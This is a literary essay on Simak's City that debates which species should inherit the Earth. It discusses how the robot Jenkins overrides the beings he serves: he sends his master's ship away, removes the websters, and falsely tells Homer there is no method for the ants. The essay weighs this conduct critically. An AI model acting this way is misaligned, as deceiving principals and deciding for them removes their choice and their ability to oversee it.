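The case for Jenkins is that an exception would weaken the ban on killing. The animals keep the peace because the rule applies to everybody, and the wolf in "Aesop" had already noticed one exception, the flea powder. If the dogs poisoned a whole people for taking up room, a warden would find it hard to tell a wolf why he may not eat a rabbit, especially when there are too many rabbits. The dogs have also been sending surplus animals to other worlds by lottery, so they could hardly justify killing the ants to avoid moving themselves.

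Even asking the dogs about the poison would have been risky. The idea came from a webster and from Jenkins, whom Homer knows as a legend, so the dogs might have taken it as advice. If they had refused, they would still have known from then on that the ants could be poisoned. Without the poison they stood to lose the Earth, but they had other places to live. One reader in the book-club discussion *City Question 7* makes the same point and asks why the dogs shouldn't leave the Earth to the ants.

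Another reader in that discussion sees nothing noble in the silence. This reader cites a line by Neil Peart, the lyricist of the rock band Rush, that choosing not to decide is still a choice, and argues that Jenkins simply let one group push out the other. A third complains that Jenkins makes nearly all the crucial decisions in the book. His decision to stay silent affects every animal on the planet, and also the captured robots and the sleepers in Geneva, whom nobody thinks of. Rufus and the other robots stay behind with devices in their heads, and the sleepers are left behind too. When Jon Webster was awake, Jenkins let him go back to sleep without telling him that ants were about to take over the land around him.

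Jenkins can't use his old reason for hiding things, either. He once kept the truth about humans from the dogs to protect their pride. Homer has now heard that truth from Andrew. It offends him at first, but within an evening he decides that it doesn't matter whether dogs or websters came first, because the Earth is home to both. Since he accepted this so quickly, he could probably also have coped with learning how humans dealt with ants.

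Jenkins had good reason to keep the recipe to himself, but he could also have told Homer the truth without giving it away, instead of pretending there was no method. He might have said that the websters' way was to kill, and that he would have no part in it. Homer would then have known what he was giving up and why, and he might have gone back to his idea about the robots.

Jenkins's secret got out anyway. "The Simple Way" is one of the tales the dogs tell their pups, and it includes both the sugar and the slow poison. The dog editor reports that some suspect the tale is a later forgery, but he doesn't mention the poison.

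## Which species should inherit the Earth

Readers who ask which species deserves the Earth at the end of *City* may mean which behaves best, which lasts longest, or which has a right to the planet. These may be different species, since a gentle species can die out, and one that covers the planet may have no better claim to it than the animals it pushes aside. In "The Simple Way", the dogs behave best and the ants get the land, but nobody establishes a right to it.

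### Who behaves best

Ewald chooses the dogs. In the passage on "The Simple Way" that the Simak Bibliography reprints, he calls them the superior species because they despise killing and would sooner give up their land than fight for it. Even if Jenkins had left the choice to them, giving up the Earth would have been easier for them than for a human nation, because they, unlike any human nation, have plenty of other Earths to go to. Most humans also gave up the Earth without a fight when they went to Jupiter, and Ewald gives them no credit for it. He could answer that they left for something they liked better, while the dogs are leaving a home they care about. Sharp (2023) writes in *A Pastoral Philosophy of Clifford D. Simak* that the dogs had kept the Webster house as a shrine.

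Kelly, in Black Gate, sees a hint in "Hobbies" that the dogs are also superior because they can reach a truth humans ignored. That would make them more perceptive, but not kinder. The cobbly in "Aesop" knows how to cross between worlds before any dog does, and it uses that knowledge to hunt.

The dogs' good record also depends on robots, which run the factories and treat the sick animals. Without somebody to make the meat substitute, the wolves would soon be eating rabbits again. In *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City* (1995), the science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg quotes Simak as saying that he made both the dogs and the robots "the kind of people I would like to live with".

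The robots would be the obvious heirs if patience and skill were enough, but no robot asks for the Earth and nobody offers it to them. Jenkins looks after the dogs for thousands of years, and the wild robots build spaceships. Jenkins also plays a part in almost every change of power on the planet. Sharp thinks that he, rather than any human, is the tragic hero of the book, because he keeps settling the fate of others while trying to be useful. In "Huddling Place" (1944), Jerome Webster finally overcomes his fear and packs for Mars, but Jenkins has already sent the ship away because he knows that his master never goes anywhere. Later, Jenkins's plea for human leadership persuades Jon Webster to seal Geneva. Jenkins then removes the websters himself and withholds the poison from the dogs.

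The humans had a respectable case of their own, but Jon Webster and Jenkins never let them make it. Sharp notes that by the time of "Paradise" nobody in the Solar System had committed a murder for 125 years. Tyler Webster did not break that record, even though he thought that killing one man would save his civilization. Humans also gave the dogs speech and meant to go forward with them as partners. The man who suggested poisoning the ants thought they were just a household pest.

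The ants are harder to judge. They don't kill anyone in the story, but they drill into robots' heads and take the robots away to work. That looks like slavery, unless the ants don't know that robots can think. The dogs' household has little standing to object, since Jenkins once told the robot Shadow that he was only a pair of hands.

### The evidence against humans

For most of *City*, humans decline without violence. Jerome Webster can hardly leave his house, the mutants care for nobody, most people choose to live on Jupiter and the rest take up hobbies. In a review on the Simak Bibliography's page for *City*, D. Cloyce Smith finds only isolation and loneliness in the book, not a real apocalypse. Sharp also traces the decline to a loss of fellowship. In "Aesop", however, Jenkins argues that humans can't help becoming killers, based largely on one young man's bow. One could fairly object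 that this is thin evidence for sending a species away.

One reply is that Simak's first readers didn't need the evidence in the story, because they had lived through the war. Simak had followed it more closely than most; Sharp describes him as a wire editor in Minneapolis who read reports from around the world all day. According to Kelly, Simak wrote in a 1976 foreword of the "horror that men would inflict on one another", with the events in Europe and a possible atomic war in mind. Vredenburgh, also in Black Gate, cites Silverberg's claim that Simak wrote "Desertion" in 1943 in direct response to reports of the Holocaust.

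The atomic bomb explains less of the series than one might expect. Simak had published the first four stories, including the one with the first talking dog, before Hiroshima. He was already thinking about atomic war, since in the opening story the threat of it fades once people leave the cities and no crowded targets remain. The bomb's influence is clearer in "Aesop", where Jenkins expects the bow to lead to atomic bombs.

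World War II explains why Simak thought so badly of humans. But it doesn't show that violence is inborn, because wars also require governments, armies and factories, and the websters have none of these. The 125 years without a murder suggest that it isn't inborn.

Brown (2019), in *Gone to the Dogs*, suggests a second reply by reading the tales as allegories, each with a lesson about the human condition, like Aesop's fables. This reading defends "Aesop" as a story, since a fable doesn't have to prove its premises. But it weakens Jenkins's conclusion as a claim about real people, because a fable can warn readers against killing without showing that they are unable to stop.

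Simak also called the series "a sort of wish fulfillment". He was describing a world he thought there ought to be, and he said that its inhabitants had to be dogs or robots "because people were not that kind of folks". Silverberg, who knew him as a warm and kindly man, calls the result an excursion into misanthropy. Simak's remark also bears on Ewald's ranking of the species. Simak started by assuming that the dogs were good, so the stories can show what he found lacking in people, but not which species would do better in charge. Sharp reports that Simak said in an interview he couldn't bear a future dominated by humans, but Sharp finds much more hope for them in the later books.

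### Jenkins the butler

Most of the robots in *City* are servants, though Simak may have wanted robots for neighbours. In a passage Kelly quotes from "Huddling Place", Simak describes the new country estates as having "robots in place of serfs". The SF Encyclopedia calls Jenkins excellently depicted but his behaviour in the earlier stories "uncomfortably Stepin-Fetchit-like". Stepin Fetchit was the stage name of Lincoln Perry, a Black American actor who became famous around 1930 for playing lazy, servile characters. Jenkins isn't lazy, but the comparison does fit a butler who, in "Hobbies", is delighted at the thought of having masters again. The idea of a servant built to enjoy serving is convenient for anyone who would like to have servants.

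Among Simak's other robots, Shadow resents his position, while Andrew and the wild robots manage very well without masters. Jenkins changes too. The blogger James Enge describes him as a minor and even mildly villainous character in "Huddling Place" who later becomes the protagonist. By the time of "Aesop", he has moved beyond a butler's role and is deciding which species may live on which Earth.

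But Jenkins never really stops serving. He still acts for the Websters long after there are none he can consult, and he still sits in a rocking chair by the fire, though he needs neither. Simak gives him power over everyone on the planet but hardly any purpose apart from the family's. The objection to the early Jenkins also applies to the later one, though the later one is far more interesting.

### Who has a right to the Earth

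Ewald praises the dogs for surrendering their property rights, but it isn't obvious how they acquired any. If the first arrivals own the planet, it belongs to the ants, who were there long before either dogs or humans. Jon Webster implied a different standard, that the strongest and most ingenious should inherit, when he allowed that the people of Geneva could earn the right to rule by breaking out. The ants have a strong claim by that standard too, since they survived Joe's boot and learned to build robots small enough to pass for fleas.

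Jenkins and Homer come closer to a third idea, that a creature has a claim to the place where it lives. Jenkins says that ants have a right to put up buildings too, and Homer decides that the Earth is home to dogs and websters alike. On this view they all share a right to the Earth, so the ants' building is wrong only when it leaves no room for anybody else.

The same principle is a problem for the dogs, because their lottery is compulsory. Archie, the raccoon who ran away from it, is in much the same position with the dogs as the dogs are with the ants, though the dogs at least give every animal the same chance of staying.

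The humans' claims differ from group to group. Those who went to Jupiter gave up the Earth voluntarily. The sleepers in Geneva did not give it up, although they used little of it. The websters have the strongest grievance, because they were born on the Earth, lived there quietly and lost it through what they thought was a picnic game. Someone could fully accept Jenkins's argument about the danger they posed and still think that he took something that was theirs.

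In an entry co-written by the critic David Pringle, the SF Encyclopedia describes the dogs as "destined to inherit the Earth". That is true of the first seven stories, but in the eighth the dogs have held the Earth for thousands of years, and Jenkins decides that they must give it up.

### Why Campbell turned the ants down

In 1951 the ants looked like the species that would last. Kirkus Reviews (1952) even said they would eventually annihilate the dogs, but this is wrong because the dogs can leave alive. Kelly credits the ants' success to their stability and draws a general rule from it, adding that humans may be doomed because they keep changing their environment.

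The fate of the other candidates is less clear. The humans on Jupiter have very long-lived bodies, but Simak never returns to them. Readers disagree about the websters. Brown thinks they died out in their new world, while Sharp has them escaping into some fantasy of the human mind. Ewald, on the Simak Bibliography's *City* page, says their removal turns out right in the end because it gives humanity a new frontier where its ambition and cussedness can begin again. But in his own summary of "The Simple Way", the websters are gone long before Jenkins comes home, so the new beginning didn't last.

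Ewald says, without offering evidence, that Campbell, who turned the story down, disliked the idea of ants inheriting the Earth. Silverberg is more careful. Asked about the rejection many years later, Simak remembered Campbell writing that "we had enough of the series", and added that he never argued with an editor. Silverberg also reports speculation among writers that Campbell wouldn't publish a story so barren of hope for humans. He finds this plausible, but also suggests that Campbell may have thought the story too inconclusive to end a famous series.

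Simak's memory of what Campbell wrote is the only first-hand testimony, and it contains nothing about ants. Campbell had already printed "Paradise", in which most of humanity gives up being human, and "Aesop", in which a robot leads the last free humans off the planet. Readers ranked "Aesop" first in its issue, ahead of an instalment of E. E. Smith's long-awaited *Children of the Lens*. The loss of the Earth alone evidently didn't put Campbell off. He may have disliked how everyone in "The Simple Way" gives in to the ants without a struggle, but neither Ewald nor Silverberg quotes him saying so.

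### "Epilog"

Campbell died in 1971. Two years later Simak returned to the series with "Epilog", which he wrote for a memorial anthology of stories by Campbell's regular authors. The story is set thousands of years after "The Simple Way". The ants' Building now covers the whole Earth except for a circle of meadow around the Webster house, five miles across by Vredenburgh's account. The dogs and humans are gone, and Jenkins lives there alone.

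Jenkins discovers that the ants are dead too. Behind the wall of the Building he finds only one sculpture, repeated endlessly, of a human boot kicking over an anthill. Andrew, the wild robot who told Homer about Joe, arrives in a spaceship and describes other worlds, some with life and a few with intelligence. "There is work to do," he says, and Jenkins goes with him, though Enge stresses how much Jenkins regrets leaving.

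Joe's heated nest had given the ants a memory, and many thousands of years later their sculptures recorded the day he kicked it over. The sculptures lend some support to Andrew's old theory that the kick drove the ants on, although they don't show whether the ants made them in anger, in worship or as a warning. The dogs also remembered humans as humans had treated them, and used to tell stories about men who would come back and pat them on the head.

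"Epilog" reverses the 1951 story's outcome for the ants' survival. Joe's ants gave up the stability of ordinary ants, grew until they covered the planet, and died out, which undercuts Kelly's example but supports his rule. If any species inherits the Earth, it is the field mice, which the Bob on Books review of *City* describes as Jenkins's only company.

The later story doesn't make Jenkins's decision not to poison the ants look foolish. He couldn't have known that they would die out, and if the dogs had stayed to wait for that, they would have been confined to five miles of meadow for a very long time. If the ants spared the meadow on purpose, though, they could take account of somebody else's home, and it might have been worth asking them for more.

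Simak thought "Epilog" had turned out all right, but he couldn't decide whether he was happy to see it in the book, and he wrote that he would have been willing not to touch upon its "note of finality and sadness". He introduced it in his own voice instead of adding Notes by the dogs. Enge points out that it couldn't be one of the dogs' legends, because no dog was there to pass it on. The dog scholars therefore don't know about Jenkins's last sight of the Earth, and they still suppose that ants may hold one of the known worlds.

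### Reviews in 1952 and since

The first reviewers liked *City* for its ideas. Kirkus Reviews made a mistake about the ants, but it found the writing better than usual and noted a sustained philosophical theme. Basil Davenport, quoted in the Gnome Press bibliography, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that the stories together had "a good deal more depth than most science fiction". August Derleth expected the book to rank among the best science fiction of the decade. In 1953 it won the International Fantasy Award over Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*. P. Schuyler Miller, reviewing it for *Astounding*, thought the new Notes, the dogs' commentary on the stories, were inferior to the stories themselves, but Brown likes them better than the frame of any other book of its kind.

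Recent critics pay more attention to Simak's low opinion of humans, and they tend to look for it in "Desertion". Silverberg calls it the key story, and Sýkora thinks the whole book should have been named after it. The last two tales get less praise. One reader commenting on Vredenburgh's review finds "The Simple Way" rather disappointing and would prefer "Epilog" as the crowning story. Sýkora takes the 2020 Retro Hugo Award as proof of the book's excellence, but the award went to the opening story, published in 1944.

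Thomas Clareson published an essay on Simak, "The Inhabited Universe", in 1976, and Ewald's book followed in 2006, but Sýkora describes a long period of scholarly neglect that is only now ending. He cites a 2014 reference work that calls *City* a forerunner of posthuman science fiction, meaning stories about what comes after humanity as we know it.

Sherryl Vint ends *Animal Alterity*, her study of animals in science fiction, with *City*. David Agranoff, a reader with a long interest in animal rights, agrees with that choice and calls *City* the most beautiful science-fiction novel on the subject. Vint values fiction that respects other creatures without turning them into images of ourselves. Simak's dogs meet that standard only in part, because they sit by the fire, run a welfare service and argue over footnotes. His ants come closer, because for most of the series neither he nor anyone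 in the stories pretends to know what they want. In "Epilog" he finally showed a human boot inside the Building.
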